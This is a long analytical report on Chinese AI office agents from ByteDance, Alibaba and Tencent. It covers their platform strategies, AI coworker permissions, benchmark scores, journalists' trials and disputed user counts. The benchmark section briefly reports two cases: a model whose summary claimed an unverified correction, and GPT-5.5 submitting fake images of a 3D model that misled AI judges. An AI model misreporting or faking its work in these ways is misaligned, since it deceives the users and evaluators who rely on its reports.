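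The owners of these platforms dominate the market, but the platforms explain little of their share. Zhu (2026), in *China's desktop AI*, reports that the three companies took around 93% of visits to desktop office agents in June. In 李梦冉's breakdown, ByteDance's 14.41 million visits came from TRAE IDE, a coding tool, and Coze, which is used to build agents. WorkBuddy accounted for nearly two-thirds of Tencent's 32.62 million visits, months before it could read WeCom messages. The three are also among China's richest internet companies, which may explain their share just as well.

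### How large are the platforms?

DingTalk serves more than 26 million organisations, according to 徐 and 周 on 2 December. In mid-September, *豆包工作打出“团队Agent”牌* (星野, 2026) put the number of organisations on WeCom at around ten million or more. Consultant Li Yingtao told 李梦冉 in July that Feishu was still smaller than both.

Alibaba also has more than 5 million cloud customers in over 200 countries and regions, while businesses use WeCom to talk with 750 million WeChat users a day.

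These numbers are hard to compare because an organisation can be a carmaker or a shop with three staff, and a cloud customer can be a foreign website with no use for a Chinese office agent. The WeChat users are mostly people that businesses using WeCom sell to, so few of them will buy WorkBuddy for a company. Still, ByteDance clearly has the fewest companies to sell to through its own platform.

### Is it costly to change platform?

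QuestMobile found that the DingTalk, WeCom and Feishu apps share 0.84% of their combined users, counting each person once. It concludes that switching platforms is expensive and that no single office agent can win the whole market.

The wording doesn't make clear whether a shared user has all three apps or any two. If it means all three, the figure is almost useless for measuring switching, because hardly anyone would need three workplace platforms at once.

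If it means any two, the conclusion still doesn't follow, because most people have one employer and most employers choose one platform. The overlap would be small even if changing platforms cost nothing.

The overlap could also stay small while many companies switched. If a company moves from DingTalk to Feishu and its staff use both apps for one month, they count as shared users only in that month. If all the shared users were in the middle of such a move, an overlap of 0.84% a month would mean about 10% of all users changing platform every year. The real rate is probably far lower, but QuestMobile would need to follow the same companies over time to measure it.

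Switching is probably hard, because a company has to move its documents, rebuild its approval procedures, reset everyone's permissions and retrain its staff. Shu says DingTalk holds so much of its customers' data and working methods that Alibaba can't expect them all to move to a new program immediately. He has an interest in DingTalk's customers staying, but the point is sensible.

A company can also change its agent without changing its platform. At Guming, Qwen Office gets much of its material from the company's Feishu documents, and WorkBuddy took commands through Feishu and DingTalk from the start. But the platform's owner decides how much another agent can see. Even within Tencent, WeCom controls WorkBuddy's access to chat records. ByteDance has little reason to give a competitor's agent better access to Feishu than its own, so owning the platform probably gives a company an advantage,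 though its customers can still choose another agent.

### ByteDance and the records in Feishu

Feishu matters to ByteDance more for what customers store in it than for how many customers it has. According to 星野, this includes decisions made in group chats, knowledge in documents, meeting notes, project milestones and who is responsible for what. Feishu keeps all of this in one system, so the agent doesn't have to piece a project together from several suppliers' programs.

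ByteDance's strategy works best for companies that document their work. According to 星野, Feishu does well among teams whose work depends on knowledge, and its customers include internet, technology and new-energy companies. An agent has much less to read at a factory where the foremen haven't written down most of what they know. ByteDance has been trying to attract more manufacturers, consumer-goods makers and energy companies, and it also hopes that people who know Doubao as a chatbot will start using it at work.

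In July, Li said that ByteDance was approaching businesses as a "technology product" company, Alibaba as a company building business infrastructure, and Tencent by directing traffic. The label for ByteDance soon became outdated. Its best-known entry in July was TRAE, and Li doubted that a reputation for coding would carry over to office work, but since August the company has based its pitch mainly on Feishu.

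### Alibaba and the procedures in DingTalk

DingTalk is strong in manufacturing, government and education, where many jobs follow a set procedure. 星野 reports that by September, Qwen Office could work with 25 parts of DingTalk through more than 1,000 commands.

徐 and 周 give an example from the food company Yihai Kerry Arawana. To price a new product, its finance staff used to look up the recipe, the market price of ingredients, stock and transport costs one by one. Now they submit a standard form, and the agent collects the data and does the calculation. The task suits an agent because the form specifies exactly what data to find.

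星野 argues that the way DingTalk works comes from top-down management, so its AI speeds up existing procedures but doesn't help much when information gets stuck between departments. That criticism was fair in September. Two months later, Qwen Office 2.0 added Xiao Q, which works across several groups at once, so Alibaba has at least started to address the problem.

Some companies will prefer an agent that follows a set procedure. Shu himself says AI doesn't suit every process, since it makes things up and uses tokens, while traditional software can repeat fixed steps quickly, reliably and cheaply.

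Alibaba treats large and small customers differently. According to Shu, small customers care most about price and ease of use, while medium and large ones first ask whether the product is secure, whether they can control it and how far they can adapt it. Many large companies already have a program where their staff start work, so Alibaba can sell them Qwen Office as a set of components, such as the model, the software that runs the agent and a place to run it in the cloud. Alibaba's experience of selling cloud services should help with these customers.

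For its other customers, Alibaba wants to reuse what it learns. Its engineers may work out ten useful jobs for an agent at one law firm, then offer them to other firms. Shu expects each project to need fewer people as these examples accumulate, but he admits Alibaba can't give every customer the same attention.

### Tencent and the individual employee

Tencent often reaches businesses through an employee who installs WorkBuddy without asking a manager. If it is useful, colleagues start using it too, and the employer then has a reason to buy a version it can control. The clearest example is the large manufacturer whose staff adopted WorkBuddy before the company bought it.

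On 18 November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that 60% of China's top 100 companies had become WorkBuddy customers, 虎嗅网 reports. The business version had reached more than 50 industries. This is impressive after eight months, but a customer can be a single department of a very large company, and such companies often buy from several suppliers. The figure is also not evidence that individual users adopted WorkBuddy first and companies followed, because Tencent had been selling the business version since June.

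Sun Linjun, founder of the AI company 实在智能, doubts that companies will naturally buy a personal assistant because people like using it. According to 徐 and 周, he has said that businesses pay for reliable results, precise permissions and compliance with security rules, and that many agent projects in the first half of 2026 never got beyond a trial. Sun sells to businesses, so this view also favours his own kind of product.

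徐 and 周 say that companies are moving from staff trying out agents to buying them for the whole organisation. If so, Tencent's early popularity will matter less over time. An employee can choose WorkBuddy because it makes good slides, but an IT department will also ask how it fits the company's approval process. Li told 李梦冉 in July that Tencent understood complicated company procedures less well than Alibaba did.

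### ByteDance's AI coworkers

On 15 September, ByteDance introduced Doubao Work Partner, an agent that a whole team shares. The company had used that name in August for Aily's assistant in Feishu, so the new product may partly have been a rebuilt version of that assistant. Selected companies tried it until 3 December, when ByteDance renamed it the AI coworker and opened it to all of Feishu's business customers.

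An AI coworker in Doubao Work has its own account, whereas the ordinary agent uses the permissions of the person who gives it a task. Zhang (2026), in *入职要老板审批，上班是个「e 人」，豆包工作 AI 同事让我们离不开了*, describes setting up an AI coworker for a technology publication. The staff gave it a name, a picture, a department and a line manager, and chose which colleagues it could work with. After an administrator approved it, it appeared in the company's directory.

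Colleagues can then give it work in a chat, a document or a meeting. It can make documents and spreadsheets, arrange meetings, send company emails and handle approvals, according to TechNode.

Handling approvals is the most delicate of these, because an approval is supposed to mean that a responsible person agreed. Beijing Business Daily's *豆包工作向企业开放“AI同事”功能* (2026) reports that companies can require that person to confirm important actions. They can also keep sensitive information separate and limit how much the agent uses. The line manager would be an obvious person to confirm these actions, which would give the reporting line a practical purpose.

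#### Memory

Zhang's team made its AI coworker a project coordinator and added it to the editors' and video team's chats. When an editor shares a news story, the coworker can find similar ideas from earlier discussions, add the story to a planning table and ask the video team when they are free to film. It can also join meetings if the meeting's owner has allowed agents and turned on AI summaries. If someone asks which articles are late, it checks the table and the chats during the meeting.

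It also remembers corrections. The publication has rules for writing about new AI models, such as how to give their names, prices and test scores. Once one editor teaches the AI coworker these rules, all their colleagues benefit, whereas with personal agents each colleague might have to copy the same instructions. The AI coworker also keeps what it learned after the editor leaves the company.

With shared memory, one editor's mistaken correction can affect everyone's work. Administrators can read and change the memory, which helps if someone checks it. Zhang is enthusiastic and does not report how often the agent's memory was wrong, so the article is better evidence of what the feature does than of how well it works.

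A private remark is also more likely to reach the wrong people when one agent belongs to several teams' chats. Keeping sensitive information separate should reduce that risk, but someone first has to decide what is sensitive, and people don't label their chat messages.

#### Links to business systems

Like the ordinary agent, an AI coworker works in other software through a connector or, in older programs, by using the screen. Zhang explains that it can also reach a company's internal systems through a network link the company sets up.

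The company also chooses which account the agent uses there. The agent can act with the permissions of the employee handling the job, or it can use a service account, a single login for everyone's requests.

Suppose a warehouse clerk may look up stock but not move it. If the AI coworker uses the clerk's permissions, it can't move stock for the clerk. If it has its own service account that can move stock, the clerk may be able to get a transfer done just by asking, unless the company also limits who may ask for what. A service account is useful for tasks that no particular employee starts, such as a nightly check, but it needs more careful rules.

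In an example from Zhang, the dairy company 认养一头牛 divides the work among four AI agents. One calculates whether there will be enough milk, while the others track production, shipping between warehouses and customers' orders. When a production line breaks down, they can detect this from a group chat, update the records and calculate which regions will run short. Four agents are more trouble to set up than one, but dividing the work means that the agent calculating the milk supply doesn't need permission to dispatch lorries.

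#### More than 1,000 companies

ByteDance says more than 1,000 companies have connected to the service. They include the noodle maker Master Kong, the drinks company Genki Forest and Bosch China, according to 厚雪商业's *豆包开始卖AI同事* (2026).

Zhang says about the same number of companies took part in the three-month trial. ByteDance published its figure on the day it opened the product to everyone, so the figure probably counts mostly trial participants. It suggests some interest beyond the internet and technology companies where Feishu is strongest, but it doesn't show how many companies use an AI coworker every day, have linked it to their own software or will pay for it.

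厚雪商业 argues that giving an agent the right information, permissions and tools matters much more than giving it a name and a department. An agent that can draft a purchase order shouldn't necessarily be able to approve it, and one that spots a fault in production shouldn't change the production plan unless a person agrees. Manufacturers, banks and hospitals have particular reasons to be careful. This seems right, and it means the companies with the most to gain from links to business systems may also be the slowest to allow them.

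### The closest equivalents from Alibaba and Tencent

ByteDance calls its product China's first team agent with its own employee identity, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包工作推出“AI同事”* (2026). The claim to be first depends on the employee identity, because WorkBuddy already let staff and agents share projects. The idea also had a foreign precedent. 星野 notes that Anthropic released Claude Tag in June for the American workplace chat service Slack, where it has its own identity and memory and anyone in a channel can give it work.

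Alibaba's closest equivalent to ByteDance's AI coworker is Xiao Q, the digital employee in Qwen Office's shared spaces. Xiao Q belongs to a piece of shared work rather than to a department, as ByteDance's coworker does. A five-person team collecting coupon details from shops may not need its agent to have any identity beyond that shared work.

In September, 星野 contrasted ByteDance's approach of presenting AI as a new colleague with Alibaba's approach of adding AI to DingTalk's existing messages, meetings and approvals. That contrast was much weaker after Xiao Q launched in November.

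Tencent's closest equivalent combines those shared projects with the WorkBuddy bot in WeCom. The bot accesses company data through an employee's sign-in, so it seems closer to a personal agent that can join a group than to a staff member with its own department. WeCom also has a separate assistant, Dayuan, which makes the comparison harder still.

The difference hardly matters for many jobs. A manager who wants a weekly summary of three group chats could probably get one from any of the three products. A separate identity is more useful when a job lasts for months and the people doing it change.

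### Partnerships with business-software makers

A workplace platform doesn't hold everything an agent needs. Sales records are usually in customer relationship management (CRM) software, while orders, stock and accounts are in enterprise resource planning (ERP) software. A factory may have another system for production. An agent with access only to the workplace platform may therefore be able to read every chat about a late delivery but not find out where the goods are.

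In September, Alibaba announced it was working with SAP, the German ERP company, and Salesforce, the American CRM company, to let agents use the data in their systems. 徐 and 周 report that Tencent's WorkBuddy has similar partnerships with companies including Xiaoshouyi (销售易), a Chinese business-software company.

Alibaba wants Qwen Office and other business software to connect in both directions. Enterprise Context, its searchable store of company records, can include data from SAP or Salesforce. Shu says Alibaba has to reorganise this data, not just copy it, so that an agent can follow the links between, say, a customer, an order and a product. Alibaba is also adding Qwen Office's abilities to programs such as Salesforce, so that staff can use them without opening another program.

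Tencent's open platform goes further in that second direction by putting WorkBuddy's agent inside other firms' products. This lets Tencent reach a company through software the company already uses, even if it has never chosen WeCom.

ByteDance has emphasized tools more than well-known partners. Its announcement of the AI coworkers lists types of software, such as CRM and production systems. Companies can write their own connections to this software or let the agent operate it through the screen. They don't have to wait for a software maker to make a deal with ByteDance, but they may have to do more of the work themselves.

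Alibaba's partners should appeal most to large companies and multinationals that already use SAP or Salesforce, while Tencent's are more useful to Chinese companies with local software. In either case, the agent must still be fitted to each customer's data, permissions and procedures. 徐 and 周 report that suppliers send their own engineers or use partner firms to do this. A company that has been modifying its SAP system for fifteen years will probably need a lot of that help.

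### The three strategies compared

| | ByteDance | Alibaba | Tencent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting asset | Records in Feishu | DingTalk's procedures and Alibaba's cloud customers | Contacts in WeChat and WeCom, and WorkBuddy's popularity with individuals | 徐 and 周; 李梦冉 |
| First customer | A company that already uses Feishu, or an employee who knows Doubao | An organisation that already uses DingTalk or Alibaba Cloud | An employee who installs WorkBuddy | 星野; 李梦冉 |
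| Route to company data | Feishu permissions, AI coworkers' own accounts and links to business software | DingTalk, Enterprise Context, SAP and Salesforce | The employee's files, WeCom with authorisation, and software partners | Zhang; 郑玄; 虎嗅网 |
| Main weakness | The smallest workplace platform | Better at speeding up set procedures than at work between departments | WorkBuddy and WeCom belong to different business groups and do not fully share records | 星野; 李梦冉 |

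## How reliably do these agents finish office work?

AI office agents usually deliver work that looks finished but often contains a mistake that someone has to find. Controlled tests provide the most careful evidence, but they measure language models running in other software, so their scores do not apply directly to WorkBuddy, Qwen Office or Doubao Work. Journalists have tried the actual products, though only on a handful of tasks. Customer cases supplied by vendors describe real work at real companies, but they omit the details needed to check their figures.

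### SaaS-Bench

SaaS, or "software as a service", means programs that people use through a web browser. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) installed 23 such programs, filled them with realistic data and set 106 tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare administration and software projects. Of these, 99 need at least two programs, and most take more than 100 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models they tested, drafted the tasks, and human experts revised them.

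A model has to click and type in the browser as a person would, with no access to the databases behind the pages. Each task has a list of checkpoints, such as whether a bill exists with the right amount and date. One score gives partial credit for each checkpoint the model passes, with some worth more than others. The other score counts a task only if the model passes every checkpoint.

| Model | Partial credit | Whole tasks finished | Finished, out of 106 |
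|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9% | 3.8% | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 High | 43.8% | 1.9% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.2% | 1.9% | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 High | 37.0% | 3.8% | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 34.1% | 0.9% | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 29.9% | 1.9% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 0% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 0% | 0 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 27.1% | 1.9% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash High | 23.3% | 0.9% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.3% | 0.9% | 1 |

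Three more models, from DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax, took only the 74 tasks without images or documents. They finished one task between them.

Doubao's model finished two fewer tasks than the best models, a difference too small to mean much. The partial scores separate the models better, and Doubao's model was well behind on those. 郑施婧 attributes the 1.9% to Doubao 2.1 Pro, the model Doubao Work launched with, but Shi and colleagues tested its predecessor.

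Most failed checkpoints were for records or files that the model had never created. A user would probably notice a missing invoice, but would find it harder to notice an error Opus 4.6 made when it had to approve an expense claim in one program and enter the bill in another. It dated the bill 19 March instead of 20 March, spotted the mistake and opened the bill to correct it, but moved on to the payment without checking that the correction had worked. Its final summary gave the date as 20 March. The model received 80% of the marks even though it had not finished the task. A user can pause an agent and take over, but would have had to catch this mistake more than 100 steps into a 210-step job.

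### How small errors multiply

Suppose that the ten slides Meng, the invented sales manager, asked for depend on 12 things going right, from finding the correct sales table to labelling the last chart. If the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, the chance that it gets all 12 right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 12 times:

0.95^12 ≈ 0.54

Meng would get a flawless presentation just over half the time. With 20 things to get right instead of 12, the chance would fall to 36%. To have a 90% chance of getting all 12 right, the agent would have to get each one right about 99.1% of the time.

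Shi and colleagues use the same example to explain why the models finished so few whole tasks. The example assumes that one mistake makes others neither more nor less likely, which is often untrue in office work. In another of their tasks, Opus 4.6 had to create a client company in an accounting program but filed the client under its contact person's name. The invoices, payment and balance depended on that record, so they failed too, and Opus 4.6 lost 10 of the 33 marks because of that one mistake.

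When mistakes bunch together like this, an agent finishes more tasks than you would expect from its average score. Opus 4.7 earned about 44% of the marks. If it had an independent 44% chance of passing each checkpoint, it would finish a 12-checkpoint task about once in 20,000 attempts, but it finished four out of 106 tasks. Some tasks were also much easier than others, which has the same effect.

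The multiplication is therefore useful as a warning about long jobs, but it predicts poorly how often an agent will finish one. 郑施婧 mistakenly treats the checkpoint score as the success rate for a single basic action. A checkpoint is usually the result of many actions, and an agent can correct some of its mistakes before reaching it.

### Newer models and paid remote work

SaaS-Bench came out in May, and newer models have since replaced most of those it tested. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for 657 tasks in simulated versions of 40 office programs, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. The score is the share of objectives a model completes without breaking a business rule. Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 48.6%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 48.5%. The tasks differ from those in SaaS-Bench, so comparing the two sets of scores can't tell us how much the models improved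 in two months.

Scores are much higher on OSWorld, which tests how well models operate a computer and generally uses shorter tasks. The Aggregate Digest lists ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro, sold as Doubao 2.1 Pro, at 78.8% in June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 89.3% for the model of the same name on a newer version of the test, which gives partial credit. Operating the interface is no longer the main difficulty for the best models.

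The Remote Labor Index measures whether an agent can do an entire paid job. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI打工大排行* (2026), it consists of 240 real projects from the freelancing site Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

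The best agent's score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), scored 41.3% on high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

This is very fast progress, but the 41.3% shouldn't be compared with the 3.8% on SaaS-Bench, because a client may accept a good floor plan with a small flaw, while one wrong date is enough to fail a whole SaaS-Bench task. The freelance projects include plenty of design work that Meng will never need, and they don't test whether an agent can keep records consistent across a company's own systems.

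Some of the improvement came from the software around the models. In July's test, results improved when a second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending faulty work back to be redone. But AI judges used in place of human ones still scored work much too highly, overrating GPT-5.5 nearly threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of its 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model itself.

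Ordinary staff work remains difficult even for the newest models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The same model can also do better in one product than in another. In a comparison by Yutori (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 41.2% in Claude Code but 35.1% in OpenClaw. Seed 2.1 Pro scored 30.7% in Claude Code, but it could do better or worse in Doubao Work, which runs it in different software and gives it Feishu's records. Fable 5.2's results show what the best agents can now do, but they are a poor guide to what Meng would get from a Chinese product running Doubao, Kimi or GLM.

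### One sales table, three totals

On 13 September, 雷峰网 gave WorkBuddy, Qwen Office and Doubao Work the same sales table and instructions. The table had inconsistent date formats, refunds, orders from other quarters, missing departments and suspicious amounts. All three returned a spreadsheet, slides and a summary, but their first-quarter totals differed.

| | Qwen Office | WorkBuddy | Doubao Work |
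|---|---|---|---|
| Orders counted | 33 | 32 | 34 |
| Northern region, yuan | 434,400 | 1,214,400 | 1,214,400 |
| Sales with no department, 22,100 yuan | Kept as a separate item | Left out | Kept and marked for checking |
| Total, yuan | 1,351,900 | 2,109,800 | 2,131,900 |

The highest total is 57.7% above the lowest, but two decisions, rather than arithmetic errors, account for the entire difference. Qwen Office's total for the north is exactly 780,000 yuan lower than the others, which matches the amount of a suspicious order in the table. WorkBuddy left out the 22,100 yuan with no department. The three agree on everything else, including the eastern and southern regions.

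Whether the large order should count depends on whether the sale was real, which the agents couldn't tell from the table. Including the order makes the north the best region by a long way, while excluding it puts the east first. A careful employee would ask someone before making the slides. This test supports 雷峰网's argument that the greatest danger is an unconfirmed judgement presented as a finished report.

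The agents also checked their work differently. Qwen Office wrote tests for its own code and caught a serious mistake that had deleted normal orders. In WorkBuddy, a main agent recalculated a helper's results and made nine corrections. Doubao Work made no mistakes that needed correcting in this test, but it copied all 38 rows into its code twice and mainly checked that its files matched. That check might have missed a wrongly copied number.

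雷峰网 acknowledges that the test used each product's default settings without establishing exactly which model was running, and that the products loaded different skills. One table is also far too little evidence to rank the products.

### Counting tea shops

A month later, DoNews' *WorkBuddy、豆包、千问、Kimi横评* compared the three products and a Kimi agent using 4,510 drinks-shop records. The records covered five brands from January to September, so a shop open all year appeared nine times. Each agent had to write an analysis of about 2,000 characters and make a visual report.

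Qwen Office made the worst mistakes. One brand's three airport shops appeared in 27 monthly records, and Qwen Office reported 27 airport shops. It reported 700 shopping-centre shops for another brand, which had 237 shops in total, 83 of them in shopping centres. Anyone who knew the business would notice these errors, but a new employee might not.

WorkBuddy was the only product to remove duplicates from the September records, which reduced the count from 942 shops to 940. This was good practice but made almost no difference to the result. WorkBuddy then gave the share of the largest brand's shops in shopping centres as about 60%, when the correct figure was 43.3%, and gave 57% instead of 65.3% for another brand.

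Doubao Work missed the duplicates and put a few shops in the wrong class of city. It made smaller mistakes than the other two products, so on this evidence its analysis was the most accurate. It delivered one long web page with seven interactive charts, which suits someone reading alone but is awkward in a meeting. Qwen Office and WorkBuddy each made 12 slides with too much text. WorkBuddy included a page explaining its method, which should make its errors easier to trace.

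The two tests don't produce a consistent winner. Qwen Office checked its calculations carefully in September, but in October it counted the same shops nine times. All three products may have changed between the tests, and the same version can also do well on one attempt and badly on the next. SaaS-Bench found this variation too. Keeping the best of three attempts at each task raised models' partial scores by about eight percentage points.

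### Trials of a single product

雷晶 published a trial of Doubao Work the day after its launch and asked in the title whether WorkBuddy had met its strongest rival. Readers can't answer that question from the trial because 雷晶 did not give WorkBuddy any of the tasks.

Doubao Work did well on the creative jobs. It wrote a marketing plan for three autumn milk teas, then made posters and a video in a matching style. Its report on rival office agents was up to date and linked to sources, but it included so much detail that the main points were hard to find.

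It was less consistent with 雷晶's own files. It left out two links in a table of articles, but then compared the drafts and final versions of several reviews without obvious omissions. It drew up editing rules from that comparison and turned them into a skill. When 雷晶 tried the skill on part of a review, it identified the problems but made only small changes to the wording. The rules included a warning against overconfident judgements, but the edited conclusion was about as confident as before.

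骁云's trial of Qwen Office contains almost no failures. Qwen Office summarised a chat, booked a meeting and wrote a report on the smart-home market in about 40 seconds, with a table of brands' market shares. When asked for more evidence about what consumers wanted, it added percentages and sources. 骁云 praises the report's structure but does not describe checking any of the numbers, and does not comment on the one clear mistake, a pie chart in place of a bar chart.

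Both trials show that the products can open the right files and deliver usable drafts. But a market-share table can look excellent and still be wrong, and the two comparisons that checked the numbers found far more problems.

### Customer cases

The dairy company 认养一头牛, which divides its supply planning among four agents in Doubao Work, reportedly cut its supply calculation from four hours to 30 minutes. This is plausible because software can collect stock and order figures faster than people can.

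The figure can't be verified because it is unclear who timed the work, how many calculations they timed, and whether the 30 minutes includes a person checking the answer. If checking adds an hour, the company saves two and a half hours per calculation instead of three and a half. The number of wrong answers matters even more, since a mistake could leave a region short of milk.

Setting up the agents also takes time. If engineers spent 80 hours connecting them to the company's systems, for example, the agents would have to complete about 23 calculations to save that much time at the claimed rate. That would take about a month for a daily job and nearly two years for a monthly one.

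Alibaba's customers tell similar stories. 徐 and 周 report that 中控技术, an industrial automation company working with Qwen Office, used to need more than five days to turn a site visit into a finished proposal and now needs one day "at the fastest". This compares the usual time before with the best time after, so the average saving could be much smaller. The article doesn't say whether the faster proposals won as many orders.

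The food company Yihai Kerry Arawana uses Qwen Office to price new products. The calculations used to take its finance staff several days, but 徐 and 周 do not say how long the agent takes or how often staff have to correct the price. The company could check this fairly easily by having the agent price 20 products that its staff have already priced by hand, then recording the differences and the time spent correcting them.

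## Which product has the most users?

Alibaba's Qwen Office has the most users by the latest count. QuestMobile counted 46.71 million monthly users in October, ten million more than for Tencent's WorkBuddy. WorkBuddy led every earlier ranking, and Qwen Office probably overtook it mainly because QuestMobile's newer figure includes people who use Qwen Office inside DingTalk. WorkBuddy may still have more daily users.

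### Visits in June

Analysys published the earliest of these rankings on 20 July. It counted 60.62 million visits to 17 office agents for computers in June. WorkBuddy had 20.97 million of those visits, up from just over 8 million when it launched, according to 李梦冉. ByteDance's TRAE IDE came second, and Alibaba's QoderWork came third with 7.88 million.

A count of visits would include a person who opened WorkBuddy every working day in June about 20 times. QuestMobile later reported that WorkBuddy's monthly users grew by 647.1% in the third quarter, to 32.35 million in September. That implies roughly 4.3 million users in June, with an average of about five visits each.

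It also isn't clear what the figure counts. 李梦冉 describes it as visits to web pages from a computer, but Zhu describes it as visits through desktop programs. A count of web page visits would include someone who looked at WorkBuddy's website but never installed the program, and could miss someone who used the program every day.

TRAE IDE's second place is also open to dispute. Jiang Qingyun, the agent developer, told 李梦冉 that it was "a bit awkward" because TRAE IDE, unlike WorkBuddy and QoderWork, competes with coding programs such as the American product Cursor. The argument for including it is that some people use coding agents for office work.

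WorkBuddy would still lead if TRAE IDE were left out. Its share of the visits would rise from 35% to between 40% and 44%, and ByteDance would have only Coze in the ranking. But the same objection applies to Tencent's CodeBuddy, which Analysys also counted, so a fair comparison of the companies would drop both. Separating office agents from coding tools has become harder since 9 October, when ByteDance merged TRAE Work with its coding program, TRAE Code, according to 李梦冉's *3大巨头、19款应用，争抢AI时代的第一张船票* (2026).

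In July 李梦冉 argued that visits from a computer are worth more than visits from a phone, because companies can buy phone traffic with giveaways, while people who open an office agent on a computer probably have a document to write. The argument has some merit, although Tencent had given away WorkBuddy credits in the spring too. Ignoring phones also became a bigger omission by September, when QuestMobile was counting more users of AI office products on phones than on computers.

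### Monthly users in August, and Alibaba's 30 million

Xsignal counts monthly users, so each person counts once a month, however often they return. 杜 and 罗 published Xsignal's August figures for the five largest products, which include Baidu's agent Baidu Dazi (百度搭子, roughly "Baidu Buddy") and iFlytek's speech-to-text product 讯飞听见.

| Product | Monthly users, August | Change from July | Minutes per user | Uses per user |
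|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy | 11.37 million | +72.9% | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| Baidu Dazi | 7.88 million | +203.7% | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Coze | 4.49 million | −9.0% | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| 讯飞听见 | 1.40 million | −8.7% | 25.9 | Not given |
| Qwen Office | 1.22 million | +298.2% | 9.1 | 5.2 |

The five products' user counts add up to 26.4 million, but Xsignal puts the whole market at 21.15 million. Xsignal presumably counts each person once in the market total, even if they use several products. If so, many people were already using more than one.

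Alibaba announced on 4 September that Qwen Office had passed 30 million users in its first month, more than half of them business users (叶, *千问办公上线首月用户数突破3000万，企业用户占比过半*, 2026). That is about 25 times Xsignal's figure for August.

*办公AI江湖* (王雪然, 2026) describes the 30 million as a count of registrations, which helps explain the gap. It also points out that Alibaba released no figures for daily use, retention or payment alongside that number. New users received 2,000 credits for signing up, and people could open Qwen Office directly from DingTalk. The most popular critical comment under the announcement said the number was useless because DingTalk users had got Qwen Office by default.

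Nobody has confirmed the comment, and Xsignal may have missed people who used Qwen Office only through DingTalk. Still, 30 million is a poor measure of use because, unlike a monthly user count, it includes people who registered and then stopped using the product. Alibaba's count of business users has the same weakness. It had passed 55 million by December, according to 徐 and 周, which is more than QuestMobile's count of all Qwen Office users in October. It probably includes staff whose employers signed up but who don't use the product themselves.

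### QuestMobile's September ranking

Tencent's WorkBuddy had the most monthly users in September, with 32.35 million, according to figures QuestMobile released on 20 October. Baidu Dazi had 9.77 million and Qwen Office had 7.91 million. Doubao Work came fifth, although ByteDance's Doubao chatbot had 419 million users that month.

QuestMobile's figure for WorkBuddy was nearly three times what Xsignal had reported for August. If WorkBuddy had kept growing at August's rate of 73% a month, it would have reached about 20 million by Xsignal's count. It may have grown faster, since Tencent was spending heavily on it, but QuestMobile probably also counts more kinds of use, as 李梦冉 describes its WorkBuddy figure as covering several devices.

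Baidu's second place was a surprise. Its agent grew by 1,567.5% in the quarter, faster than any other product in the ranking, but it started from fewer than 600,000 users in June. Its phone app only came out in August. Ding Boran, an investor at 德物资本, doubts that the agent can get far into companies, because Baidu has no workplace platform the size of WeCom, DingTalk or Feishu. Without one, staff have fewer chances to come across the agent, though Baidu can still connect it to other companies' systems.

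李梦冉 warns against treating the September ranking as settled, since several of the products had been out for only a month or two. QClaw made the top ten in the same month that Tencent announced it would shut the product down.

### Why Qwen Office was first in October

QuestMobile's next report, published at the start of December, reversed the order. 界面's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026) gives the October figures for the top three, totalled across devices.

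| Product | September | October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Office | 7.91 million | 46.71 million | Nearly six times as many |
| WorkBuddy | 32.35 million | 36.67 million | +13% |
| Doubao Work | Fewer than 7.91 million | 19.26 million | At least 2.4 times as many |

It would be strange for Qwen Office to gain 39 million users in a month in which WorkBuddy gained four million, though real growth on this scale is possible. No new feature obviously explains it, since version 2.0, with its better links between phones and computers, only came out on 9 November.

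More likely, QuestMobile changed what it counted. 徐 and 周 say its figures include people who used Qwen Office through DingTalk. In an account of the September ranking, 李梦冉 dates Qwen Office's arrival from the launch of its desktop program and doesn't mention use inside DingTalk, which suggests that QuestMobile had left out most of that use.

If the number of people using Qwen Office outside DingTalk had stayed at 7.91 million, DingTalk would account for 38.8 million of October's users, or 83%. If that number had doubled, DingTalk would still account for about two-thirds. Without DingTalk, Qwen Office would have had more users than WorkBuddy only if the number of people using its own programs had grown more than 4.6-fold in a month.

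It is reasonable to count people who use Qwen Office inside DingTalk. Alibaba designed it to work there, and an employee who asks it to summarise a group chat is using it as much as someone who opens the separate program. 徐 and 周 say that QuestMobile counted only people who interacted with Qwen Office during the month, not everyone who had access to it. Their article is very favourable to Alibaba, but the size of the figure supports this claim. DingTalk has 800 million users, according to 王雪然, so a count of everyone with access would probably be much higher than 46.71 million.

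A ranking by monthly users may count anyone who asks a single question in a month. It doesn't distinguish people who download a separate program, who have usually decided to try it, from people who occasionally and idly click a button in an app they keep open all day.

A fair ranking would also count people who use Doubao Work inside Feishu and WorkBuddy inside WeCom. 徐 and 周 don't say whether QuestMobile counted these users. Including WeCom would have added little to WorkBuddy's October total, because WorkBuddy only joined WeCom's contact list on the 14th. DingTalk serves far more organisations than WeCom or Feishu, so including workplace platforms helps Alibaba most, even if all three are counted.

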